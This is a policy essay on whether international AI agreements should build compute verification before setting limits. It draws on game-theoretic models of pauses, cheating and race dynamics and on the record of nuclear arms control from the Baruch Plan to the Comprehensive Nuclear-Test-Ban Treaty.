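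Waiting can also change how evenly matched the rivals are. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Gan calculates that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the cost in the main example no pause could begin. So if the follower closes the compute gap while everyone is building verification tools, it may be harder to deter by the time better tools arrive.

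A wider lead would shorten the pause. The main example assumes that each country would win half of the control at stake in an open race. If the leader expected to win 60%, the follower would gain less from the pause and more from breaking it, and the pause would last only 2.9 months. The leader might prefer to negotiate from strength, but it needs a follower that still has something to gain from an agreement.

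Deterrence fails if nobody believes that the victim would respond. In the main example, a leader that discovers cheating does better to restart the race than to wait. Gan then tries the much higher risks of the scenario that supplies many of the model's other inputs, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would now rather keep waiting, even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to restart the race is empty and no amount of monitoring helps. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the pause is then worth keeping until month 10.4. This leaves open how two rivals would get through the first six months.

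Gan says that no evidence guides the model's national values. The model includes the resources that monitoring requires but not the damage that inspections might do to a country's security. Even where monitoring is good enough to make a pause possible, both governments still have to choose it, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium in which neither country would gain by stopping alone.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) takes a simpler approach, comparing agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. Under an agreement that relies on verification, a state could defect suddenly, but if the checks report almost immediately, it might have only hours to do something decisive and could not quietly build a large lead. On this view, the speed of detection matters at least as much as its reliability,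 because a tool that catches every violation after a year would be of little use against a rival that needs six months to win.

### Who gains from delay

A monitoring period can also change who is ahead when the limits begin, but it favours neither side if both sides' training runs grow at the same rate. For example, the leader's largest training run might use four times as much compute as the laggard's, with both increasing their runs fourfold each year. When the limit starts, the leader's level becomes the cap for both, so the leader stops there and the laggard reaches it one year later. This is true whether the limit starts today or in three years, because the leader's run will be four times as large as the laggard's on either date.

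That balance is sensitive to the laggard's growth rate. Each delay to the start date leaves the laggard closer to the leader if it grows fivefold a year, but further behind if it grows threefold.

| Start of the limit | Wait if the laggard grows threefold a year | Wait if it grows fourfold | Wait if it grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 15 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| After 1 year | 18 months | 12 months | 9 months |
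| After 2 years | 21 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| After 3 years | 25 months | 12 months | 5 months |

The wait is the time from when the limit starts until the laggard reaches the cap. Delay helps the laggard in the last column and the leader in the threefold column.

Nobody knows these growth rates in advance, and governments tend to be confident about their own programs. If the leader expects the threefold column and the laggard expects the fivefold column, both will think that waiting helps them, and neither will hurry to agree on a limit. If the leader instead fears the fivefold column and the laggard fears the threefold column, both may want the limit immediately. Even if they shared a forecast, one of them would have a reason to stall.

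Even where delay favors neither rival, it reduces safety, because a cap set after three years of fourfold annual growth is 64 times as high as one set today.

The result changes if the treaty fixes the cap as a number in advance. Suppose the cap is four times the size of the leader's largest run today, and the leader would reach it after one year and the laggard after two. If the limit starts within the first year, the exact date makes no difference, because nobody has reached the cap yet, and the two are level after two years. If the limit starts after two years, the leader has already completed runs four times the size of the cap, while the laggard has only just reached it. Unless the treaty makes the leader give up those models, the laggard can never legally match them.

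A cap set on the day it takes effect lets the laggard catch up eventually, whatever the date. If the cap is fixed in advance, a leader that expects to pass it soon has a strong reason to delay the start until it has done so. A laggard would want the treaty to specify both the cap and the start date, or to cover models that developers have already trained.

### Stalling, and building up before the first count

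If the cap is set at the leader's level on the day the limit begins, the leader could make the laggard wait 18 months instead of 12 by doubling the size of its largest run just beforehand. The laggard doesn't have this reason to rush, because its own level doesn't affect the cap.

A treaty that instead froze each party at its own level would make both rush to buy chips during the monitoring period, including some they might not otherwise want, to get a larger allowance afterwards. Those purchases would speed up the race that the monitoring period was meant to help slow down.

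How the treaty uses the baseline declaration also determines how a party would want to lie about it. If a larger declaration earns a larger allowance, parties will overstate what they have, which inspectors can check fairly easily by asking to see the chips. If every declared chip comes under restrictions, parties will understate what they have, and inspectors will have to find the undeclared chips. Most proposals for AI agreements would give parties a reason to understate.

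An undeclared chip is more useful than a declared one to a state that might cheat later. It increases G, the gain from cheating, because a larger secret cluster can train a better model, and it lowers p, the chance of detection, because inspectors have no record of the chip to follow. The state can set aside more undeclared chips if there is a longer gap between the announcement of monitoring and the baseline declaration. The parties therefore have good reason to hold the baseline declaration early, whether they set limits before or after building verification.

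A state deciding whether to stall makes a similar calculation. Suppose each month of delay is worth 1 to the state, and each month of obstruction carries a 5% chance that the other side walks away from an agreement worth 10. The average loss from a month of stalling is 0.5, which is less than the gain of 1, so the state stalls. Limits that begin only when p passes an agreed threshold would make stalling easy, since obstruction keeps p low.

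The other side could make stalling less attractive. MIRI's draft treaty has a rule that chips inspectors can't check must be powered off. A stalling state might lose 2 a month in business under that rule, and it would then no longer gain from obstruction. A fixed starting date would stop obstruction from delaying the limits, but a state could still weaken the monitoring beforehand and have a better chance of cheating once the limits began.

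### What monitoring gives away

Monitoring has a drawback besides its cost, because inspectors who visit a data center to check one thing will learn other things too. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare.

The model has two states in a long-running dispute. In each period, the first state can secretly invest in new arms, and the second can respond by arming too, imposing sanctions or attacking. The first state can stay closed, so that its rival must rely on intelligence gathering, or open itself to monitoring. Monitoring makes cheating easier to detect, but the rival may also learn from it how to do better in a conflict.

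A deal must then leave the inspected state open enough that the risk of detection deters it from cheating, but closed enough that the other state would not prefer to exploit what it has learned. If deterrence needs a 40% chance of detection, but any access that gives more than a 30% chance would show a rival how to disable the country's data centers, no level of access meets both requirements. Both states know that either the inspected state would cheat or the other would exploit what it learned.

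Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring revealed nothing useful in a conflict, some deal would always be possible without perfect monitoring, however tempting it was to cheat. This strong result depends on convenient assumptions: inspections cost nothing, they never produce a false alarm, and the states can divide the benefits of peace however they like. Coe and Vaynman test the theory on historical cases, including Iraq's weapons programs.

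Their account of what makes inspections dangerous has mixed implications for AI. They expect fewer problems where the relevant sites are few, large and owned by civilian firms. Many data centers fit that description. They expect more problems where a technology has close civilian equivalents, or where the same building holds other secrets. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online publication on defence and strategy, notes that a single cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs. An inspector checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips, where the bottlenecks are, and which facilities do national-security work.

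A monitoring period without limits looks worse in Coe and Vaynman's model, where a state that opens itself up receives better terms in exchange. A state that admits inspectors before any limit applies gets only similar access to its rival and the hope of a later agreement. If negotiations then fail, it cannot take back what the inspectors saw. Openness creates a second commitment problem, because the inspecting state may not be able to promise convincingly that it won't use what it learns.

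Better monitoring technology does not necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that tools such as small satellites and AI analysis collect information useful both for checking compliance and for planning an attack. If a new sensor makes cheating easier to detect but reveals just as much other information, the two states may be no closer to a deal.

#### Who would join a warning system

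War on the Rocks considers an agreement that would not limit AI progress. The United States and China would each declare training runs above a set size in advance and let the other monitor them. Each would get warning of the other's advances without having to slow down. A verification-first agreement would look much like this in its early years.

Both sides might want the warning that monitoring provides if neither expected a small lead to last, because the burden of an emergency effort to catch up could outweigh the benefits of secrecy. But a leader that expects to turn its lead into a lasting monopoly has no reason to join, since warning would help the laggard respond before it was too late. Monitoring alone therefore helps some states and hurts others, so not every state should be willing to take it as a first step. The state with the most to monitor may be the one that refuses.

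The article proposes filterability as a remedy for the exposure of secrets. The monitoring system would separate information about compliance from everything else it could reveal. An inspector might learn that a run stayed below the threshold without learning how the laboratory organised it. The inspected state could check for itself what the system had collected, kept and passed on, so it would not have to trust the inspectors to ignore sensitive information.

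In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, filtering would raise the amount of monitoring a state can safely accept, perhaps above the amount deterrence needs. According to War on the Rocks, it is still conjecture whether anyone can build such a system to withstand a determined government. Even limited compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when an analyst compares them with power consumption, satellite images and hiring. A rival could also store the reports and examine them later with better AI.

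Filtering is a reason to do technical work before inspections begin, which favours building verification first. It would not persuade a leader that expects a monopoly, because that leader objects to the warning itself, which a filter would still have to let through.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Another possible drawback of monitoring without limits is that it lets rivals see how close they are to each other. Some models predict that rivals who know they are close will take more risks.

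*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how cautious to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's caution is the probability that its AI works safely. If it doesn't, there is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Enmity is how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who succeeds) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

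They compare three situations. With two teams, maximum enmity, and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing about any team's capability, including their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

When the teams know each other's capabilities, a leader with a rival close behind reduces its caution until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can assume it is probably well ahead, so it can be careful. Disaster then requires a weak winner, which happens only if both teams are weak.

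The paper presents the danger of information as a general result, but its formulas include an exception. When teams don't mind losing very much, seeing each other's capabilities can make disaster less likely. For example, if enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with full knowledge and 78% with private knowledge.

The model also assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption. Two states again trade safety against speed, but a lead now only improves the odds of winning. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead matters. If one state is ahead by 0.2 after subtracting its safety effort, it wins about 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 98% of the time when decisiveness is 20.

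Sharing information has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, because the laggard is unlikely to win and the leader has little to fear. States that discover they are close cut back on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger in most races, so public knowledge of capabilities makes them safer. The second is stronger when decisiveness is high, which means above about 6 in the high-enmity case that they plot. At that level, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

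It is hard to say which kind of race AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is difficult to quantify, but they expect it to be high when developers know clearly what leads to success. AI fits that description fairly well if more compute reliably produces better models. In that case, learning how many chips the other has is the kind of information that would make two close competitors less careful. If progress depends more on unpredictable new ideas, the same information would probably do less harm and might do some good.

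The gap between the rivals also matters, and it can change during a monitoring period. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, finds that a moderately hostile laggard holds back from using a dangerous technology until it catches up with the leader. Two states might therefore be far enough apart to be cautious when a monitoring period begins, but become less cautious as the gap closes.

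None of these race models includes an agreement to stop. The states learn about each other and then keep racing, which describes monitoring with no end date fairly well but describes monitoring that leads quickly to limits poorly. The information that tempts two close rivals to cut corners would also let them confirm that both had stopped. The models are therefore a stronger argument against a long gap between monitoring and limits than against monitoring itself. Filtering could also reduce the temptation to cut corners, if inspectors reported only whether each state had kept the rules and not how far it had progressed.

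### The values that models cannot supply

With G between 5 and 60 and L between 5 and 15, the threshold in the inspection example could be anywhere from 25% to 92%. Satellites and informants might already be good enough to support a limit if the threshold is near 25%, but even a decade of work on verification might not be enough if it is near 92%.

Theory cannot narrow the range, because each value depends on facts or beliefs outside the model. G depends on whether a lead of a few months would bring lasting power or disappear when the rival caught up. L depends on what the victim would do after catching the other side cheating, and governments have said little about that. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, ends its analysis at detection without specifying a response. It also does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's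 enforcement at home.

The chance of detection is uncertain because estimates depend on how large a hidden site would have to be before anyone noticed it. *How to Catch a GPU* uses a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, based on one analysis of public information, and acknowledges that smaller sites might or might not be detectable.

The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker that knows the odds of getting caught. In practice, a leader's decision to cheat depends on what advisers say the odds are, and a government that wrongly believes it can hide a data center will try to, however good the inspectors are. Joint trials, in which each side hides something and the other tries to find it, could change those beliefs before any limit took effect, although a trial that went badly would show both sides how to cheat.

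## What nuclear arms control shows about each order

Between 1946 and 1996, governments tried setting limits on nuclear weapons and arranging monitoring in almost every order, sometimes promising limits before they had worked out how to check compliance and sometimes after. They distrusted each other and had much to lose, so their conduct is a fair test of the models' predictions about stalling, last-minute buildups and hidden capacity.

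### Who should disarm first

In March 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, advisers to the State Department proposed a plan in the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They had little faith in inspectors, because fuel for a power station and fuel for a bomb go through many of the same steps. Inspectors would have had to follow the material from the mine onwards and guess what its owners intended. The advisers wanted an international authority to own the uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. Any national plant of that kind would then be a violation, whatever its purpose.

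Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once an adequate control system was operating effectively. The system would take effect in stages, and no country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator.

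Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first outlaw the bomb. According to a newspaper report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, they would have three months to destroy their stocks and six months to pass laws punishing violations. Committees would work out the means of control, and the veto would stay.

Each order favoured the country that proposed it. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would have kept its bombs during the early stages, while the Soviet Union opened its territory to uranium surveys and gave up the right to build the most important nuclear plants. Under Gromyko's plan, bombs would have been destroyed in the first three months, when only the United States had any. The Soviet Union could have continued the crash program that Stalin had started in August 1945, and nobody would have been able to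 see it.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the episode's lessons for AI governance in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. They say Gromyko's proposal was completely unacceptable to Washington because it called for early American disarmament. Historians believe that Moscow expected this and made the proposal for propaganda. But American support for Baruch's plan was also weak. Truman had lost interest by mid-1946, and some officials backed the talks because they could blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed.

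The Soviet position shifted a little. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, describes a scientific adviser warning in October 1946 that his country seemed to oppose verification altogether. The next month Stalin approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Soviet diplomats later accepted periodic inspections of declared plants but offered almost nothing on undeclared ones, which worried the Americans most. The UN commission backed the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It found that a ban alone could not protect the countries that kept it, according to a telegram from Gromyko to Moscow that the Wilson Center has published.

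The talks lasted until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test. The Soviet Union gained most from the interval because it built a bomb in that time. The United States was patient partly because of a bad forecast. In 1945 two of the government's senior scientists, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, expected a Soviet bomb in three to four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb program, thought 20 years was much more likely. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute part of his confidence to his belief that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's uranium output. Prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it. A leader that thinks it has 20 years may believe it has time for a slow, staged transition, but it probably doesn't if it actually has four.

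A better sequence would probably not have saved the deal. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. If Gromyko was right, the argument about order was mostly a pretext for refusing the deal.

### The experts go first

By 1958 the two sides were considering a narrower measure, a ban on nuclear tests. Tests are unusually easy to police because an explosion sends out signals that cross borders. Before any political talks, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August to work out whether they could detect violations. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for the CIA, describes what they agreed.

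Instruments could detect a one-kiloton explosion in the air or the oceans by its pressure waves, radio pulse or fallout. Underground tests were harder to identify because only seismic waves revealed them at a distance, and earthquakes produce similar waves. Western scientists calculated that telling a one-kiloton test from an earthquake would take about 650 control posts worldwide, while the Soviet side proposed 100. The conference settled on a system for explosions of five kilotons and above, with 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. Even that network would leave between 20 and 100 events a year unidentified, and inspectors would have to visit the sites.

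The Soviet scientists tended to make detection look easy, which would have limited the number of foreigners on Soviet soil. But they gave way on the points that mattered most to Western governments. They accepted sampling flights over national territory with foreign observers on board, 15 to 20 control posts inside the Soviet Union with at least 30 people at each, and on-site inspection in principle. Many of the American delegates had arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a ban it could evade. Scoville says the conference changed the minds of all the Western delegates he discussed this with, partly because the Soviet side kept asking for a more sensitive system. This is good evidence for starting with technical work, because at this conference it taught each side something about the other's intentions as well as about seismology.

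The next day Eisenhower (1958), in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, proposed negotiations from 31 October and offered to stop American testing for a year once they began. He would extend the halt a year at a time, provided that the inspection system was "installed and working effectively" and that other arms control was making progress. In most verification-first plans for AI, the limit cannot start until the monitoring works. Eisenhower would have let the limit start before the monitoring was in place and lapse if the monitoring failed to arrive. This puts pressure on whichever side wants the limit to last to get the monitoring working.

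Both sides hurried to test before the talks opened. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union began a full-scale test series on 30 September, after a unilateral pause of some months. The United States conducted its Hardtack II series in October.

Hardtack II also undermined the experts' report. Its findings on underground explosions had relied heavily on a single American test, Rainier, from September 1957. The new explosions gave better data, and American analysts concluded that underground tests were harder to identify than the experts had thought. The White House announced this on 5 January 1959, less than five months after the experts' conference ended. The Soviet government had made real concessions to get the report and did not want to reopen it. Also in 1959, American physicists worked out that a country could greatly muffle a test by setting it off in a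 large underground cavity.

An agreed technical standard can go out of date before anyone has built the verification system. This complicates any plan in which a panel certifies that the tools are ready, because opponents of the limit can cite each new way to cheat as a reason for another study.

### Three years without an agreed monitor

The halt in testing began without a treaty, control posts or inspectors. After two Soviet tests in the first days of November 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for almost three years. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume after giving notice, but it did not resume at that time. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would test again and did so on 1 September. Its new test series included the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons.

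Scoville had judged in 1958 that Moscow would openly abandon an agreement before risking being caught in a violation. Events fit that judgement fairly well, since the moratorium ended when Moscow openly resumed testing, which seismographs could not have prevented. Inspectors at the test site might have noticed the preparations, which must have taken months. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a major series in the atmosphere. The side that had prepared to leave gained from the moratorium, and how long the other side was vulnerable depended more on how fast it could resume testing than on how well it could monitor.

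The Pentagon's research agency continued its research on detection throughout, under the name Project Vela, which covered seismology, ground instruments for detecting high-altitude tests, and satellites. Vela put standard seismographs in dozens of countries and greatly improved the study of earthquakes as well as explosions. The first Vela satellites went up in October 1963, a few days after a test ban came into force.

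### Three inspections or seven

Vela's results narrowed the dispute. In 1961 American negotiators wanted as many as 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. By early 1963 they were asking for seven, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three. War on the Rocks argues that both numbers came from political judgements about how much doubt and how much spying a government would tolerate, not from seismology.

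A rough calculation shows why the gap could still matter. Suppose that the instruments record 20 unidentified events in a country in a year, some of them secret tests, and that inspectors randomly choose which sites to visit.

| Secret tests among the 20 events | Chance that three inspections reach at least one | Chance that seven inspections reach at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 2 | 28% | 59% |

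With the payoffs used earlier for a state tempted to cheat, deterrence required a 40% chance of detection. Neither three nor seven inspections would deter a country that needed only one test, but seven would deter a country that needed two. In practice, inspectors would pick the most suspicious sites, which raises the odds of detection. But reaching the right site would not by itself prove that a test had taken place, because the debris stays deep underground, and Scoville thought a team might have to drill many hundreds of feet to get a sample.

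The negotiators left the problem unsolved. The treaty they initialled in Moscow on 25 July 1963 and signed on 5 August bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) calls it the first major formal arms control agreement between the two sides in the Cold War. Each government could already monitor those three environments from outside, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It also let both sides keep developing weapons. About three-quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place underground, most of those after 1963.

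Existing monitoring thus determined what the limit covered, and testing moved to where monitoring was weakest. The treaty was still worth having because it ended most radioactive fallout. But the full ban came only 33 years later, and a partial limit that removes the most visible harm can also remove much of the public pressure for a full one.

### A limit both sides kept for years before ratifying it

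In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The cap was due to apply from the end of March 1976. Neither country ratified the treaty until more than 14 years later, but both said they would respect the limit in the meantime.

The dispute was about how to measure the size of Soviet tests. American officials estimated it from seismic waves, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration charged that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the cap. Many seismologists disagreed, because the rock under the main Soviet test site carries seismic waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada, which makes the same explosion register as a larger one. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research body that served Congress, found the record consistent with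 Soviet compliance.

According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 and proposed to settle the matter by having each side measure an explosion at the other's test site. A Soviet team was at the Nevada Test Site on 17 August 1988, according to the centre's *Lab-to-Lab*. An American team measured a Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan that September. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the wave's speed gave the yield. The teams could then compare that figure with the seismic estimate.

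A new protocol in 1990 provided for seismic monitoring and on-site inspection. The Senate approved it 98 to 0, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*, and the treaty came into force on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with making ratification possible.

That account is correct but incomplete. The experiment settled a question that arguments over readings from distant seismographs had not. The James Martin Center also calls it a product of the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. American scientists could have measured a Soviet explosion at close range in 1978 if the Soviet government had let them in. After a decade of stalemate, the two sides took about a year to go from meeting in Geneva to carrying out the test in Nevada. Neither side seems to have gained much from the delay, because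 both largely stayed within the limit anyway.

### A monitoring network still waiting for its treaty

Meanwhile, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union reopened talks on a complete test ban in 1977 and described the treaty they planned in a 1980 report. UNIDIR's *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* covers the report's provisions on scope and verification. The talks then lapsed as relations worsened. A separate Group of Scientific Experts, which had been meeting in Geneva since 1976, continued its work. It designed a system for exchanging seismic data between countries and ran large international trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. The trials showed where stations were too sparse and where analysts in different countries read the same signal differently.

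This was a nearly pure case of building verification first, since the work went on for two decades with no limit in sight. It became useful when the politics changed. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and the diplomats who wrote the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the mid-1990s could build on a design that scientists had already tried. The treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, however small, opened for signature on 24 September 1996.

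The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also contains the strictest verification-first clause of any of these agreements, requiring the monitoring system to be able to do its job on the day the treaty takes effect. According to NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*, states set up a commission in Vienna on 19 November 1996 to build the system of more than 300 seismic, underwater, sound and radiation stations. Most of them are working. Analysts using the network identified all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

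The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force. NTI counts 187 signatories and 178 ratifications, but the treaty can take effect only after ratification by all 44 states on a list of countries that had nuclear reactors in the 1990s. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when opponents argued, among other things, that nobody could detect very small tests. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. According to the encyclopedia article *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, states that have not ratified typically cite regional security or a rival that has not ratified either.

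Better monitoring has not led the United States to ratify the test ban treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* notes that President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification but ultimately did not. In 2018 the Trump administration said that it would not seek ratification but would continue to support the monitoring system. A government that wants to keep its own options open benefits from information about other countries' tests but has little reason to move from monitoring to limits.

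The network has probably still done some good. A country that breaks an informal halt in testing knows that the world will find out within hours, and those observing the halt do not have to wonder whether an ambiguous tremor was a test. An AI monitoring system that never led to a treaty might similarly help stabilize an informal understanding between governments, if they had one.

### Obligations first, inspectors later

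The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons set limits before verification was in place. When it came into force in March 1970, its members without nuclear weapons were bound not to acquire them. Article III gave them 180 days to begin negotiating an inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a further 18 months to bring it into force. Under these deadlines, a state could be bound for two years before inspectors had a legal right to check its compliance.

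Some states took much longer. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 but had no inspection agreement in force until April 1992. Inspectors soon found that their samples did not match its declaration of how much plutonium it had separated. A deadline for verification has little effect if states face no consequences for missing it.

Iraq had its inspection agreement on time, but its case exposed a different weakness. The IAEA's inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material during the 1980s and reported nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they found a large secret program to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at undeclared sites, and some at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, in buildings close to the ones inspectors had been visiting. The agreements gave inspectors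 routine access to the material that states declared, and Iraq had not declared the rest.

The failure led the IAEA to approve a stronger model protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors broader information and access to more places, including some where a state has declared no nuclear material. This is the best historical case for setting limits first, because the obligation already existed when the monitoring failed. Governments could argue about how to repair the monitoring without debating again whether Iraq was allowed a bomb. But the repair came 27 years after the treaty took effect, and only a war revealed how much the inspectors had missed. The new protocol also applied only to states that chose to accept it.

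The treaty is also a poor guide to a deal between two leading rivals. It recognised five countries as nuclear powers and let them keep their arsenals. Those five could tolerate years of weak verification because a violation by a smaller state would not have overturned the balance between them.

### Counting and destroying together

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, is the case with the smallest gap. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles and bases at the signing. The treaty came into force on 1 June 1988 and baseline inspections began a month later. The Soviet Union was destroying missiles that summer while inspectors were still checking the lists. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles,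 1,846 of them Soviet.

Harack and colleagues cite this treaty as a case in which new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of possible agreements. The inspection rules were far more intrusive than any the superpowers had accepted before, and allowed inspectors to live for years outside a missile factory in each country. Three features of the deal made rapid verification easier, and AI chips share none of them fully. The missiles were at known military bases. The ban was complete, so any missile of the forbidden type was a violation, and inspectors did not have to judge how anyone was using it. Both countries also kept thousands of long-range warheads, so a few hidden missiles could not have changed the balance of power.

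Even so, the baseline was incomplete. In 1990, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria were found to have missiles of a banned type, which the Soviet Union had supplied before signing and had not listed. American officials objected strongly, but the treaty survived, probably because the missiles were few and both governments wanted to keep it. A state that found a rival's undeclared AI cluster might be less tolerant, because it could not know what the cluster had already produced.

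### Does ready monitoring bring agreement?

| Case | What came first | Gap between the limit and agreed monitoring | Who gained during the gap or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch and Gromyko plans, 1946 | Neither | No agreement | The Soviet Union, which built a bomb |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Limit | Monitoring never arrived | The Soviet Union, which was readier to resume |
| Limited test ban, 1963 | Each side's own monitoring | None needed | Both, since they could test underground |
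| Threshold treaty, 1974 | Limit | More than 14 years | Neither clearly |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Limit | Up to two years on paper | States that hid programs, such as Iraq |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Both, almost together | One month | Neither clearly |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Monitoring | Limit not yet in force | States that want to keep the option to test |

The nuclear cases only partly support the idea that states agree to what they can verify. The 1963 treaty and the 1990 ratification fit it well, but the comprehensive ban does not. It has the best monitoring of any agreement in the table and has been pending longest. Between 1958 and 1963, the technical groundwork was more advanced than in many later negotiations, yet the two governments still couldn't close the gap between three inspections and seven.

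Looking only at the successes also exaggerates the effect of monitoring. Governments tend to fund joint experiments and open their test sites when they already want a deal, so better relations may have produced both the experiments and the treaties. Gorbachev's policy explains the joint measurements of 1988, the inspections of missile bases that year, and the Soviet testing halt of 1990 better than any advance in seismology. A fair test of building verification first would need a case in which new monitoring arrived while relations stayed bad. Vela comes closest. It helped reduce the American demand from 20 inspections to seven, but the remaining gap between the two sides was political.

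The record still supports a weaker claim, that tested tools let leaders move quickly and ask for less once they are willing to act. The negotiators of the 1996 test ban had existing tools to build on, while those of 1963 had to leave out underground tests because the tools for detecting them were not good enough. On this view, building verification early is a sensible precaution against being unprepared, but it gives little indication of whether leaders will become willing.

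### Demands for verification as a way to stall

Asking for better verification is one of the most respectable ways to oppose an agreement. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records American officials, who had the Hardtack II data, discussing whether to drop Eisenhower's second condition, which tied the test ban to wider disarmament. One argument was that the United States would be "in a far better public relations position" if the talks broke down over controls instead. The officials understood that the public would accept inadequate controls as a reason for failure more readily than the disarmament condition, though this does not prove that they wanted the talks to fail.

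The Soviet Union, by contrast, stalled by refusing access and calling inspection a cover for espionage. This accusation was sometimes right, and Coe and Vaynman's theory that monitoring can reveal secrets useful in war explains why a state might refuse in good faith. Outsiders can't easily tell such a refusal from a tactical one.

One way to tell them apart is to see what happens when the other side gives in or the technology improves. The American demand for inspections fell as Vela produced results, which suggests that much of the concern was genuine. In 1987, by contrast, the United States initially proposed very broad rights to inspect suspected intermediate-range missile sites. Once the Soviet Union showed that it would accept intrusive inspection, American agencies and defence companies began to worry about Soviet inspectors in their own buildings, and the United States scaled the proposal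 back. After the threshold treaty's verification problem had been solved to the Senate's satisfaction in 1990, the George H. W. Bush administration still did not want further limits on testing.

War on the Rocks similarly warns that domestic opponents of an AI agreement could use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance. A verification-first agreement could make this harder by stating in advance what evidence would be good enough. The experts of 1958 tried to do that, but better data overturned their standard within months. Drafters of an AI agreement would need a rule for revising the standard without letting each revision restart the argument over whether to have a limit.

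### Explosions, missiles and chips

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, and no government can entirely prevent that. A training run sends out no comparable signal, so AI agreements will lack this advantage that the test bans had. The most relevant part of the test-ban record for AI is therefore underground testing, where governments took longest to agree and where outside instruments left doubt that only access could remove.

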